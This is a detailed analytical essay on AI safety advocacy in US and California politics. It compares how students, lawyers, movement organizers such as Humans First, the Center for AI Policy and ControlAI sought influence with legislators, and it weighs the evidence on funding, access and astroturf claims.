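People who came through effective altruism usually lacked political experience. Ten weeks of part-time training can cover how a bill moves through committee, but not which members dislike each other or when an aide's polite interest means no. Technologists in other programmes describe the same gap. Victoria Houed, who went through TechCongress, told Roll Call that she had arrived knowing only what she saw in the news. She learned that a person's committee, seniority and place in the leadership mattered more than good ideas. Lars Erik Schonander had briefed congressional staff for a think tank before his TechCongress year, and had felt odd recommending policy without ever having worked in Congress.

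A year in a congressional office partly fixes this, but it also makes people harder to classify by background. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow started as a newcomer paid by a nonprofit and then joined the committee's staff. When people like that leave Congress, they are both EA-trained and Hill veterans.

Experience in government does not guarantee good political judgment. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed AI licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND later said the draft was not final. Alstott had already worked in the Biden White House, where people learn to expect leaks. Politico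 obtained the email within six months, and his request for confidentiality made an ordinary policy proposal look like a secret.

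## Students and lawyers

Encode's first members had even less political experience than most people who came to AI policy through effective altruism. Sneha Revanur was 15 when she founded it as Encode Justice, and its volunteers were high school and college students. Its leaders moved toward professional staff after finding how hard it was for students to change laws. By July 2026 it employed two lawyers and Seve Christian, a former aide in California's legislature.

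### What students bring

Students can approach a legislator as constituents, and an office that ignores an unknown nonprofit will usually answer a voter from the district. They can also claim to speak for the people who will live longest with AI and any law regulating it. And they cost little because they are unpaid volunteers.

These advantages have limits. Most high school students can't vote, and many college students vote where their parents live. Volunteers also need someone to recruit and train them. The Center for AI Policy employed a community organizer with more than ten years of experience, according to its director, Green-Lowe.

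Young advocates also attract reporters because of their age. In April 2024, KQED's *Meet the 19-Year-Old From Silicon Valley Leading the Youth-Led Charge on AI* described Revanur as fast becoming her generation's leading voice on generative AI.

Revanur came to doubt the approach. In May 2026 she told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that her network could get many people to call their members of Congress but struggled to turn those calls into political results. She was also uneasy about claiming to speak for the public, because people's views on AI differ widely and many are still vague. Her doubts deserve some weight because she stood to gain from that claim. Encode now brings in groups and people who already have a stake, such as child-safety groups and parents who blame AI companions for a child's death, and lets them speak for themselves.

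### Demonstration day

On February 24, 2025, the Center for AI Policy brought teams from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building to show congressional aides what AI systems could do. According to MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025*, four members of a student club at MIT presented two of the exhibits, one on automated phone attacks that could trick people on a large scale and one on AI systems that deceive people strategically.

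The organizers presented these students in two different ways. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) advertised demonstrations from America's leading AI research institutions, which makes the students sound like experts. When Green-Lowe appealed for donations that May, he described the event as grassroots organizing. An aide would treat experts and constituents differently, because a student who votes in the district is still a constituent even if a company's engineers contradict the student's technical claims.

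Green-Lowe wrote that a single university group can seem "idealistic and perhaps naive", while a coalition of 20 is harder to dismiss. His network had grown to 25 colleges by then. He is probably right about geography, because more campuses mean more local ties. But 25 campuses are in at most 25 of the 435 House districts, plus any others that students come from.

The network recruited student AI safety organizations, whose members had mostly joined because they already worried about AI, so more clubs of this kind don't add a new point of view. Center for AI Policy's *Policy Advocacy Network* cites a Pew poll in which 58% of Americans feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 21% feared that it would go too far. The poll is much better evidence of public opinion than the size of the network, and a lobbyist could cite it without bringing any students. Green-Lowe may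 have seen the problem, since he also planned to recruit teachers, social workers, psychologists and firefighters through their national associations.

It is harder to find out what legislators thought of the students. Green-Lowe reports that Representative Bill Foster of Illinois toured the exhibits for half an hour, and MAIA credits him with supporting the event. But Foster is a physicist, so his visit is weak evidence of how other members would react. Green-Lowe doesn't name any other member who came, or any office that changed its position afterwards.

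The best indirect evidence is his account of times when the Center had nobody organizing volunteers. Congressional aides pointedly asked its lobbyists which part of the public the Center represented, he writes, and it lost credibility when they had no good answer. He was asking for money to keep his organizers when he wrote this, but it still suggests that the students helped mainly by giving the lobbyists an answer to that question.

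Students also leave when they graduate. A senior who demonstrated in February 2025 would have left before the national day of action that Green-Lowe planned for that fall, and the Center closed that year.

### Encode's two California campaigns

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both of the California bills that made Encode well known. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the more ambitious one, SB 1047, in 2024. The following year he signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to disclose their safety measures and protects employees who report risks.

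California lets outside organizations formally cosponsor bills. Encode cosponsored both bills, and Revanur says this let its staff attend many of the negotiations over the text. She thinks advocates in other states rarely get so close to the drafting.

Two people testified for Encode in 2024. Its founder, Revanur, testified on April 2 and June 18. Sunny Gandhi, a computer scientist who had held technical jobs at NASA and Deloitte, testified on April 23 and July 2, according to CalMatters' *Sunny Gandhi*.

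Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who worked most closely with them, was then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In that role he led the collaboration with Wiener and Encode on SB 1047, according to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*. He later moved to Encode, and CalMatters' *Nathan Calvin* lists his testimony on SB 53 on July 1 and July 16, 2025.

Four of these six hearings fell in the second half of June or in July, when most students have left campus. A group that relied on student volunteers would have had trouble filling the room.

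| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Encode's witnesses | Revanur and Gandhi | Calvin |
| Calvin's employer | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Encode |
| Outside safety audits | Included | Dropped in negotiations |
| Result | Passed the legislature, then vetoed | Signed into law |

Calvin worked on both bills, so the table does not show that the lawyer succeeded where the students failed. SB 53 also required less. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose report recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections, and these became the core of SB 53. By then, new AI models that could reason through problems had made legislators more nervous.

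Revanur concedes all of this but argues that the first campaign helped later, because it built the coalition, introduced legislators to the subject and got the governor's attention. That is plausible, but two bills are too few to test it.

Her most specific claim is about the part of SB 53 that gives employees a secure way to report dangers to the state government from AI models that companies use internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. She says industry lobbyists wanted to remove that part, and it survived mainly because Encode's negotiators fought for it. Those who negotiated against Encode might give a different account. Christian was the lead legislative staffer on the bill and is in a good position to confirm or correct her, but has since taken a job at Encode and is no longer an independent witness.

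Encode's reputation changed more slowly than its staff. An article about the SB 1047 veto, reproduced in Encode's *In the News*, still called the group a "youth tech advocacy group". Its president was in fact a student throughout both campaigns, since a May 2026 copy of Encode's staff page lists her as a senior at Stanford. She founded Encode at 15, and her six years in charge spared it the worst of the turnover that usually weakens student groups.

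Encode's volunteers used to call lawmakers' offices. By June 2026, the group was trying to hire from such offices, offering higher pay to applicants who had been a congressional chief of staff, a committee staff director or a chief counsel.

### What lawyers bring

A lawyer can write a bill, amend someone else's, file comments with a federal agency and go to court.

Green-Lowe joined the Center for AI Policy as its legislative director and later ran it. He graduated from Harvard Law School in 2010 and worked at small firms, where he represented people in injury, dismissal and eviction cases. He also advised homeless shelters on the rules attached to their federal funding. He says he learned from the cases how many loopholes lie between a law and justice, and from advising the shelters how much harm red tape can do.

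The Responsible AI Act, his group's model bill, clearly reflects the first job. If several companies contributed to an AI disaster, the bill would make them jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. A large developer couldn't avoid paying by blaming a small partner with no money. But the bill would let private groups sue only when they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage, so most injured people would get nothing from that clause.

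His edits to other people's bills would have strengthened a safety office, protected its officials' financial independence or moved a new power to an agency able to use it.

The Center also made 13 administrative filings, which are written comments to federal agencies. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) links to three examples. One proposed five changes to draft government guidance on the misuse of AI models, another supported testing AI systems that the government buys, and the third suggested items for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A filing needs no sponsor in Congress, so even a small group can submit one, but an agency writing voluntary guidance is free to ignore the comments.

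Encode also used its lawyers in court. In early 2025 it filed an amicus brief (a submission from someone who isn't a party to the case) in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. OpenAI later subpoenaed Encode, and a sheriff's deputy served the papers on Calvin at home during dinner, which OpenAI called routine.

The subpoena arrived while SB 53 was close to passing. Revanur says her staff worried about losing control of their text messages and leaks of their conversations with legislators. The lawsuit had also put the bill campaign at risk, a danger that groups without litigators mostly avoid. In her statement about the episode, Revanur also praised OpenAI's intentions. She later said Encode would keep meeting the company's lobbyists in every state where it worked.

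Lawyers can hold a group back from supporting an ally. When partners ask Encode to support a child-safety bill, Calvin first checks whether the bill would restrict free speech.

### From an idea to a clause

In an early letter on AI policy, Revanur's youth network recommended an independent regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, according to The Hindu. Readers can understand from that comparison what kind of body the network wanted, but a bill has to specify where the regulator sits in the government, which companies it covers, what they must submit and what it can forbid.

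When the Center for AI Policy drafted its own version of the idea, aides kept asking which cabinet department would run the new office, so Green-Lowe's staff compared Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce, already worked on AI. But it sets standards and doesn't enforce them, and the staff learned that it didn't want to host enforcement. They decided that Commerce would need a new regulatory office.

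In the 2025 edition of the bill, the office is called the Frontier AI Administration. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the developer of a large general-purpose system would need an independent auditor to confirm that the system had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. The office would review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing a permit to deploy the system. Developers that spent less than $1 billion on training would be exempt.

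Opponents can attack each detail. The $1 billion threshold, for example, protects small companies but would also exempt a dangerous system that was cheap to train. The youth group's letter avoided that argument because it didn't set a threshold.

The wording also determines how much force a law has, as a clause about nuclear weapons shows. The aim was for a human to always make the decision to launch. Encode claims credit for putting this into the fiscal 2025 defense bill, and describes the result as official policy that a launch must always require positive human action by the president.

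Section 1638 of that law is weaker than it sounds in the summary. It states that "it is the policy of the United States" to keep AI from compromising "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in nuclear decisions. This sets a goal for officials but doesn't legally require them to keep a human in control. The softer wording may have made the clause easier to pass.

Encode says that Gandhi, the computer scientist, led this effort, which suggests that advocates don't need a law degree to get a clause into law.

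### Bills without sponsors

Even a detailed bill can't advance until a legislator introduces it. When the Center for AI Policy announced the second edition of its model bill in April 2025, it named no member of Congress as a sponsor, and Green-Lowe named none when appealing for donations the following month. The Center invited congressional offices to use as much or as little of the text as they liked.

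Green-Lowe's defense is that the bill would be ready when Congress needed it. He argues that Congress was alarmed enough to act in the spring of 2023, but that AI safety advocates had no concrete policy or political network to offer. He thinks that after a disaster, lawmakers could pass rules that had seemed impossible before, as they did with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks.

This looks less promising given Revanur's view that the federal government focuses too narrowly on whatever has just gone wrong. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, officials concentrated on cyberattacks and neglected preparations for biological attacks. If Congress reacted to a crisis in the same way, it might adopt only one section of the Responsible AI Act.

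Having a sponsor doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass, either. Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues introduced a narrower bill on AI and weapons of mass destruction in December 2024, a few weeks before Romney retired. It also called for a new office at the Commerce Department, though there is no evidence that the senators got the idea from the Center.

In California, Encode's lawyers and organizers worked with a committed legislator, but Revanur says the legislator made many of the decisions. SB 53 lost its requirement for outside audits during the negotiations. Illinois has since passed a law requiring them, and Revanur believes the work there was easier because legislators are more comfortable acting after another state has gone first.

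## Organizers from the Tea Party and the climate movement

Advocacy groups hire movement organizers for their ability to mobilize people, rather than for contacts in Congress or knowledge of AI. Organizers show this ability through a record of getting people to take part in rallies, bus tours or membership drives. Encode's teenagers had to learn this as they went, but the organizers who joined AI safety groups in 2025 and 2026 had already done it for other causes.

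Amy Kremer, the chair of Humans First, organized some of the earliest Tea Party protests in 2009, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. She later chaired a group that ran national bus tours called the Tea Party Express, then created several groups supporting Donald Trump. She also helped get the permit for the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021, but took no part in the attack on the Capitol that followed.

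Two of her early colleagues are harder to classify. Alexander McCoy, who led the group's progressive wing, had campaigned on climate change and helped organize events for Kamala Harris, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. He is also a former Marine, so he counts as both a movement organizer and a national security alumnus. Joe Allen, a co-founder, covered technology for *War Room*, the show hosted by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Allen brought an audience but isn't known for organizing it, so he doesn't fit the definition of a movement organizer.

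### How Humans First became a conservative group

Allen says he began discussing the idea in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organization in California, and the center lent it money to get started. The plan was a nonpartisan group with a left wing and a right wing. The center's staff asked Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI who could lead the right wing, and he recommended Kremer. Most of these details come from an article in Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a past funder of the center, and discloses this in the article.

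The group went public in March and started in Florida, where it held town halls in four cities within a week. It supported a state bill that would have required children to get a parent's permission before opening accounts with chatbot companions. When the speaker of the Florida House would not bring the bill to a vote, Kremer led supporters to his office, according to Spitfire News, an independent newsletter.

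A town hall in a Manhattan church later that month became the group's best-known event. Spitfire News put attendance at more than 50, and NBC at close to 75. Spitfire reports that all three speakers came from left-wing organizing and that the audience seemed to lean liberal, while Allen sat in a back corner and didn't speak. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) presents the event as more politically balanced, with Allen there for the Trump movement and Jeremy Ornstein, a former organizer for the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, there for the left.

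The organizers wanted politicians to pledge not to take money from 11 AI companies or their biggest investors. Climate groups, including Sunrise, had earlier asked candidates to make a similar pledge to refuse fossil fuel money. The 11 companies included Anthropic, the largest known donor to Public First Action.

A month later, Humans First announced that it would organize only conservatives, with Kremer as chair, and that its progressive staff would form a separate group. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the left and right use different language and work differently. Transformer reported that attacks from investors close to Trump also seemed to have played a large part. Both explanations are plausible, since a Trump supporter might distrust a group that employs Harris organizers even without hearing from those investors.

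The group lost two people because of the change: Allen, who wanted it to stay nonpartisan, and McCoy, who worked on setting up the progressive group and then left. The new hires came mostly from Trump's campaigns and movement. They included Cathy Latham, who had signed alternate ballots certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020.

On May 18, Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) revealed a letter that Humans First had organized. Its signers, including Bannon and dozens of other Trump loyalists, asked the president to have the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Steinhauser and a staff member of the Future of Life Institute also signed, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, so the signers included people who work in AI safety.

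The letter drew attention to Humans First but did not lead to the order the group wanted. NDTV's *MAGA Divided Over AI As Trump Pushes For Rapid Expansion* reports that three days later, Trump abandoned plans to sign a much weaker order that relied on voluntary controls.

### The turn to data centers

By July, the group had found that protesting data centers brought more people out. It called a national day of protest against them on July 18, and in August it announced the Data Center Revolt, a bus tour of the kind Kremer knew from the Tea Party Express.

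The bus left Texas on September 12, according to KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*. It covered more than 8,000 miles and made more than 35 stops before finishing in San Francisco, where it stopped outside the offices of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia (Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»*). At a protest in a solidly Republican county in West Virginia, Kremer told conservatives it was fine to speak out against the president's position. Trump had recently called fears about AI safety a "hoax", according to The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026). In *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, Talcott (2026) expected the tour to complicate tight races for Republican candidates.

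Few former aides or Pentagon officials could have put that kind of pressure on their own party. But the tour's demands had little to do with the May letter. Boise State Public Radio's *Conservative group calls for transparency, local input on data centers* (2026) lists the demands as local control, protection for electricity customers, and an end to eminent domain and subsidies for technology companies. Blocking a data center in one town may only move it to another, and the model it runs goes untested in either case.

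Kylie Kremer, a senior adviser, told a Utah television station that the group had started in AI safety and didn't oppose data centers as such (Fox 13's *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Box Elder County*). Many people at its protests did oppose them, and those in New Jersey wanted construction stopped immediately.

When he still led the left wing, McCoy had defended starting from everyday worries. He said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that people feel these problems now, and that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. He may be right that electricity bills can lead people to think about larger dangers, but nobody has shown that the tour did this.

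It is also hard to tell how much opposition the tour created. In Pew polling cited by Boise State Public Radio, the share of Republicans who thought data centers were mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 24% in January to 42%. But much of the anger was local and predated the tour. In Box Elder County, Utah, residents had organized against a large project and gone to court before the bus arrived.

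In October, Humans First returned to national policy with a platform called "America First AI Policy". Its proposals included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). ARI and the security alumni also support export controls, while the visa restrictions seem to come more from Kremer's own movement.

### Steinhauser and Elmore

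Steinhauser also started as a Tea Party organizer, but his group leans toward press and social media work. It mostly tries to change what conservatives hear about AI, while Kremer tries to get them to demonstrate. Steinhauser told Transformer that he had recommended Kremer because few people can both inspire others to act and handle the media. His years in Republican campaigns may make it easier for him to get meetings without a crowd.

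Holly Elmore of PauseAI US learned to organize within effective altruism, so she counts as both a movement organizer and an EA-trained advocate. She was worried about AI before she built a protest group about it. Kremer spent years building a following on the right before she took up AI, and she says she first heard of effective altruism a few months before her summer interview with Transformer.

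The two groups' demands reflect this difference. PauseAI US has kept to its one demand, a halt to training, so supporters know what it will ask for next year. Humans First has moved from campaign money to chatbots, model testing, data centers and visas in less than a year. That lets it follow public anger, but a legislator can meet its demands on zoning without doing anything about AI models.

### Is Humans First astroturf?

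In March, Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, argued in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that effective altruists had built a fake popular movement to persuade the right to support regulation. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, shared the article during the New York town hall, and his post drew more than 21 million views.

An astroturf campaign poses as a spontaneous popular movement while concealing its organizers or funders. Checking whether a group is astroturf means asking whether it hid its funding, whether someone hidden directs it, and whether it has any supporters independent of its backers.

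Critics of Humans First have a fair complaint about how it disclosed its funding. Its organizers did name their main funder, the Center for AI Safety, when reporters asked in March, and Ornstein told NBC about the loan. But Schachtel's article was already circulating when the loan became public, and he says the group's website left out the center's staff who had set the group up. Kremer has since declined to say how large the loan was, and the group had not repaid it by the summer. The group also didn't answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders.

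Kremer replies that Humans First was already independent when she joined and had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz. She also told the Washington Examiner that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years. Her claim of independence is probably right as a matter of law, because the group has been its own corporation since January. Nothing on record contradicts her claim that it took no money from Moskovitz, if she means direct gifts. But his grantmaker had given the center more than $10.5 million by early 2024, and the center then lent money to Humans First. The group still owes its founders its start-up money, so it isn't fully independent of them.

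The case that the center secretly directs the group is weaker. The center's employees founded the group, and Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), relaying a Fox News review, says incorporation records list them as its first staff. This shows who was in charge in January, but not who has made the decisions since Kremer became chair.

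In a second article in The Dossier, Schachtel argues that the April change itself proves the group isn't a real movement, because a real movement's members would have revolted and this group changed sides without any internal backlash. Allen's departure over the split undercuts this claim. Still, Schachtel has a point about how few people made the decision, since a movement with a large membership of its own would have found it harder to change its politics in a month.

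The protesters appear to be independent of Humans First. More than 30 turned up in New Jersey in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. The local residents behind the event had been fighting the data center at council meetings before Humans First got involved, and one of them, Renee Spaziani, learned who Kremer was only that day. Photographs of the group's protesters were apparently real, although a political consultant claimed they were AI-generated.

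Fox found small crowds at five other protests and a chapter of the Illinois Green Party among the organizers. Humans First had openly invited local groups to sign up, so the Greens' presence suggests that people joined for their own reasons, though Townhall takes it as evidence of a secret left-wing network. Their presence is embarrassing for a group that calls itself conservative. Kremer also can't claim these protesters as her members, since many of them would never support her on any other issue.

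So "astroturf" fits the March launch better than the protests. Schachtel has an interest of his own, since he advises Innovation Council Action, an arm of a pro-Trump AI group that doesn't have to name its donors, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*. But his main factual claim, that the center's staff set up Humans First, was correct.

### The Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion

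In late April 2026, the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group aligned with Trump, put a dollar figure on the supposed network behind AI safety. The Washington Examiner repeated the figure as $5.9 billion over six years in its May article on Humans First. The figure comes from a report that the group summarizes in *The $43 Billion Machine*.

| Amount | What the summary says it covers |
|---|---|
| $5.9 billion | Money already given by major EA donors and people connected to Anthropic |
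| $3.9 billion | Grants by Coefficient Giving |
| More than $611 million | Political donations, 99.8% to Democrats |
| $135 million | Moskovitz's own political donations, all to Democrats |
| $37.8 billion | Public pledges of future giving |

The $5.9 billion covers much more than AI policy. About $3.9 billion of it appears to be Coefficient Giving's grants for all purposes, including malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. The grantmaker's spending on AI risk stood at about $330 million in October 2023. Even if that figure has since tripled, it would be only about a quarter of the $3.9 billion. The summary doesn't break down the other $2 billion, but it lists LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings among the donors.

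The group's press release makes the number sound more partisan. *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* (Buzzetti) gives the total as $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", although the summary puts political donations at only about a tenth of that. The release also applies the 99.8% to Anthropic's founders, board and employees, whereas the summary applies it to all the donors. Donors have not yet given most of the $43 billion in the report's title.

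None of these totals shows how much reached Humans First. The only known link is the loan from the Center for AI Safety.

The report also charges that the network hires Republicans "to provide them cover" while its staff, donors and policies stay Democratic. It names half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican ties. ARI partly fits this description, because its Hill veterans are mostly Democrats and it hires outside Republican lobbyists. But companies and nonprofits of every kind hire lobbyists from both parties, because they need meetings with both. The charge would be stronger if the Republicans had no say in what their employers asked for.

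The organizers clearly had a say at Humans First. The group's founders looked for a conservative to win over conservatives, which is close to what the Bull Moose Project alleges. Within months, its progressive staff were leaving, its new hires were Trump veterans, and it was protesting against data centers that the president wanted built.

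## Whether political experience wins legislators' trust

Nearly every group described so far can get meetings with legislators or their aides, but a meeting is a weak sign of access. Green-Lowe concedes that even unwelcome groups can usually see a junior aide, because offices find it easier to humor them than to refuse.

When a legislator's office asks an advocacy group for advice unprompted, it is a sign of trust, because the office is using its own time and will look foolish if the advice is bad. A change to a bill that matches what the group asked for is a sign of influence. Both signs can mislead, since the office may ignore the advice and the bill's sponsor may have wanted the change anyway.

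### Experiments on access

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran the best-known test of who gets a meeting, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). An advocacy group emailed 191 congressional offices, asking them to meet some of its local members about a bill. The prospective attendees had all donated to political campaigns. The emails told a random selection of offices that the attendees were donors and told the rest that they were constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff took the meeting in 12.5% of cases when the email mentioned the donations, and in 2.4% when it did not.

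The experiment randomized which offices heard about the donations, so the donations probably explain the gap. The percentages come from a small number of meetings, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also measured only who came to the meeting, not what they did about the bill afterwards.

In *More than Mere Access* (2023), a survey experiment on congressional aides, Alexander Furnas and colleagues concluded that a group's campaign contributions made aides more willing to use its information as well as to meet with it. The aides were describing how they would treat a hypothetical group, and they may act differently in the office.

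*The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), by Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer, is the study closest to the work of a safety group. The researchers arranged for nonprofits to lobby randomly chosen legislators in two states, and found no detectable effect in any of four experiments. State legislatures differ from Congress, but the result is a reason not to assume that legislators who met with a group were persuaded by it.

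None of these studies varied whether the visitor had once worked for a legislator. To test the effect of political experience directly, a group could send every office the same request, mention the lobbyist's old job on Capitol Hill in a randomly chosen half, and record which offices grant a meeting and which ask for advice.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy relied on political novices at first and professionals later, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. It launched in June 2023, and its first few professionals joined the four founding volunteers that winter. Much of the volunteer team left soon afterwards for other projects, and disagreements about how to pursue the mission contributed to some of the early departures.

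The group was then short-staffed again. Green-Lowe, whom it had hired to write legislation, also managed the team, recruited staff and wrote every funding application until a development director arrived in October 2024. The Center had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year and didn't reach its full staff of ten until January 2025. Green-Lowe puts the average at about six.

Two of its lobbyists were former congressional staffers, one from each party. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to John Mica, a Florida Republican, and had worked on self-driving vehicles for the House transportation committee. Kate Forscey had advised Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, on technology. Green-Lowe says a third colleague, Mark Reddish, had a decade of Capitol Hill experience, but the jobs he lists for Reddish were at a trade association for emergency services and in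 federal agencies, so Reddish doesn't count here as a former congressional staffer.

Legis1 lists nine lobbying reports from the Center since December 2023, with total expenses of $483,720 and no outside firm. That is only about twice what Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reported for one quarter of 2024. Legis1's figures for individual lobbyists may be less reliable. It lists $531,720 in reports for Forscey, which is more than the whole group spent, so it may have counted a report twice or included another client.

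The Center's 406 meetings are good evidence of access, but they are too few to support Green-Lowe's claim of seeing most AI policy aides once a quarter. Over 23 months, they average about 53 a quarter, enough to cover roughly one congressional office in ten. The pace was probably faster by 2025, when the team was larger.

As evidence of trust, he says that legislative directors and committee lawyers routinely asked the Center for its opinion, and that several offices invited it to propose AI measures for the annual defense and spending bills. This is the right kind of evidence, but he gives no numbers and names no offices.

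Other signs of trust are easier to check. Three offices quoted the Center in press releases for bills it had endorsed. It was also the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have put $5 million toward ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to verify their customers. But a sponsor risks little by printing a supporter's quote, so these signs are weaker evidence of trust than a request for advice would be.

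The Center can cite the three offices that accepted its edits as evidence of influence. Green-Lowe describes their members as relatively senior but does not name them, citing Washington norms, so outsiders can't compare the drafts. None of the bills passed. Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, one of the two congressional candidates the Center endorsed, later sent AI chief executives a letter that echoed some wording from its candidate questionnaire, which suggests that he or an aide had read the questionnaire.

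The professionals may deserve much of the credit for this record, but Green-Lowe gives only total meetings and requests. Without monthly figures, we can't compare the volunteers' first six months with what followed. His own legal drafting might also explain the edits better than anyone's contacts do.

### Why the Center closed

In 2024, donors would write the Center six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that finding an employee took about 80 hours of work, while raising that person's salary for a year took about one hour. In 2025, funding fell by more than half. By May, the Center had about $150,000 in cash and was spending $133,000 a month. It closed later that year.

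Eight donors and funds had turned the Center down or not replied, among them Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Green-Lowe says none gave him a specific criticism of its work. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that the Center was a poor use of money. A government relations specialist who commented on his appeal suspected that press coverage linking advocacy groups to their donors had frightened some donors, but didn't know whether it had affected these decisions.

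Some people familiar with the funding put more weight on the Center's own mistakes. They thought it had hired too quickly, which left employees in jobs that didn't suit them and gaps in technical expertise. If they are right, its lobbyists' experience didn't protect it from ordinary management problems. Either way, donors rather than congressional offices closed the Center, so its failure is evidence of what funders thought of it but very little evidence of whether legislators trusted it.

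### ControlAI's alternative

ControlAI argues that a good process can replace insider contacts. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report that in five months the group briefed 18 members of Congress in person and more than 90 congressional offices, with about one staff member plus a second who joined in the final month. They describe their staff as "remarkably junior" and deny that lucky connections explain the results.

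The process resembles a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many prospects move from one stage to the next. Staff contact legislators without an introduction, brief them on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a public statement. They then encourage signers to speak publicly and act in the legislature. Each stage has a number, and Miotti and colleagues say that even a recent graduate can be told to "make it go up".

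The numbers make progress easy to follow, and the group counts a public declaration only if it mentions extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. But Miotti and colleagues go too far when they say there is no danger of a staff member misjudging their progress, because a signature from a legislator who will never mention the subject again counts as much as one from a committee chair.

ControlAI's best example is Canada, where one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 legislators in about half a year. Parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed, and they gave the group a platform because three of the witnesses worked for it. The hearings are a better sign of trust than a legislator's signature, because a committee has to set aside time for them.

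The method also depends on Miotti and colleagues' belief that the main obstacle is that legislators haven't heard about the danger, since hardly anyone wants to die from superintelligence. A comment on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a post about the plan, disputes this by distinguishing mistake theory from conflict theory. Mistake theory attributes bad policy to people's errors, while conflict theory attributes it to their opposing interests. A clear briefing by a junior employee may be enough if legislators are merely uninformed. But if companies and governments want the systems anyway, advocates also need to bargain, and political experience should count for more.

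ControlAI sees some value in contacts. With a budget of $500 million a year, it would hire advocates "with very strong pre-existing networks". In the same appeal, it asks readers to introduce it to major donors, because a warm introduction works much better than a cold email. The same is probably true with legislators.

### Meetings per staff-year

How the two groups' meeting rates compare depends on the assumptions used. Six people working for 23 months is 11.5 staff-years, so the Center held about 35 meetings per staff-year. ControlAI's 90 offices in five months with one person is a yearly rate of 216, about six times as high. Under other equally reasonable assumptions, the gap nearly disappears.

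| Group and assumption (own arithmetic) | Staff-years | Count | Rate per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, all staff | 11.5 | 406 meetings | 35 |
| Center for AI Policy, as if two lobbyists had done all the meetings | 3.8 | 406 meetings | 106 |
| ControlAI, five months with one person | 0.42 | 90 offices | 216 |
| ControlAI, nine months with 1.2 people | 0.9 | 90 offices | 100 |

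The nine-month figure comes from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which reports the same 18 members and 90 offices as Miotti and colleagues but a longer period and slightly more staff. The longer period fits better with a page on ControlAI's website, which in June 2026 dated the American briefings from mid-2025. The page also gave a total of more than 100 members and staff, but this doesn't show any growth, because 18 members and people from 90 offices already come to more than 100.

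The two groups also counted different things. The Center counted meetings, including repeat visits to the same aide, while ControlAI counted each office once. Repeat meetings take as much time as first ones and probably build trust better, but they don't add to ControlAI's count.

The Center's 11.5 staff-years also include the time its staff spent writing a model bill, running 20 events, putting out a weekly newsletter and organizing students. ControlAI's figure leaves out the colleagues who built its website and ran the email tool that constituents have used to send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. Some of those messages may have helped its one lobbyist get meetings.

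The timing also differed. Most of the Center's meetings took place before 2025, when the subject was new to many aides. By the time ControlAI began visiting Congress, the fight over state AI laws had made the subject familiar. The groups therefore can't be ranked on these figures, but the figures do show that a newcomer can get a lot of meetings without a former aide on the team.

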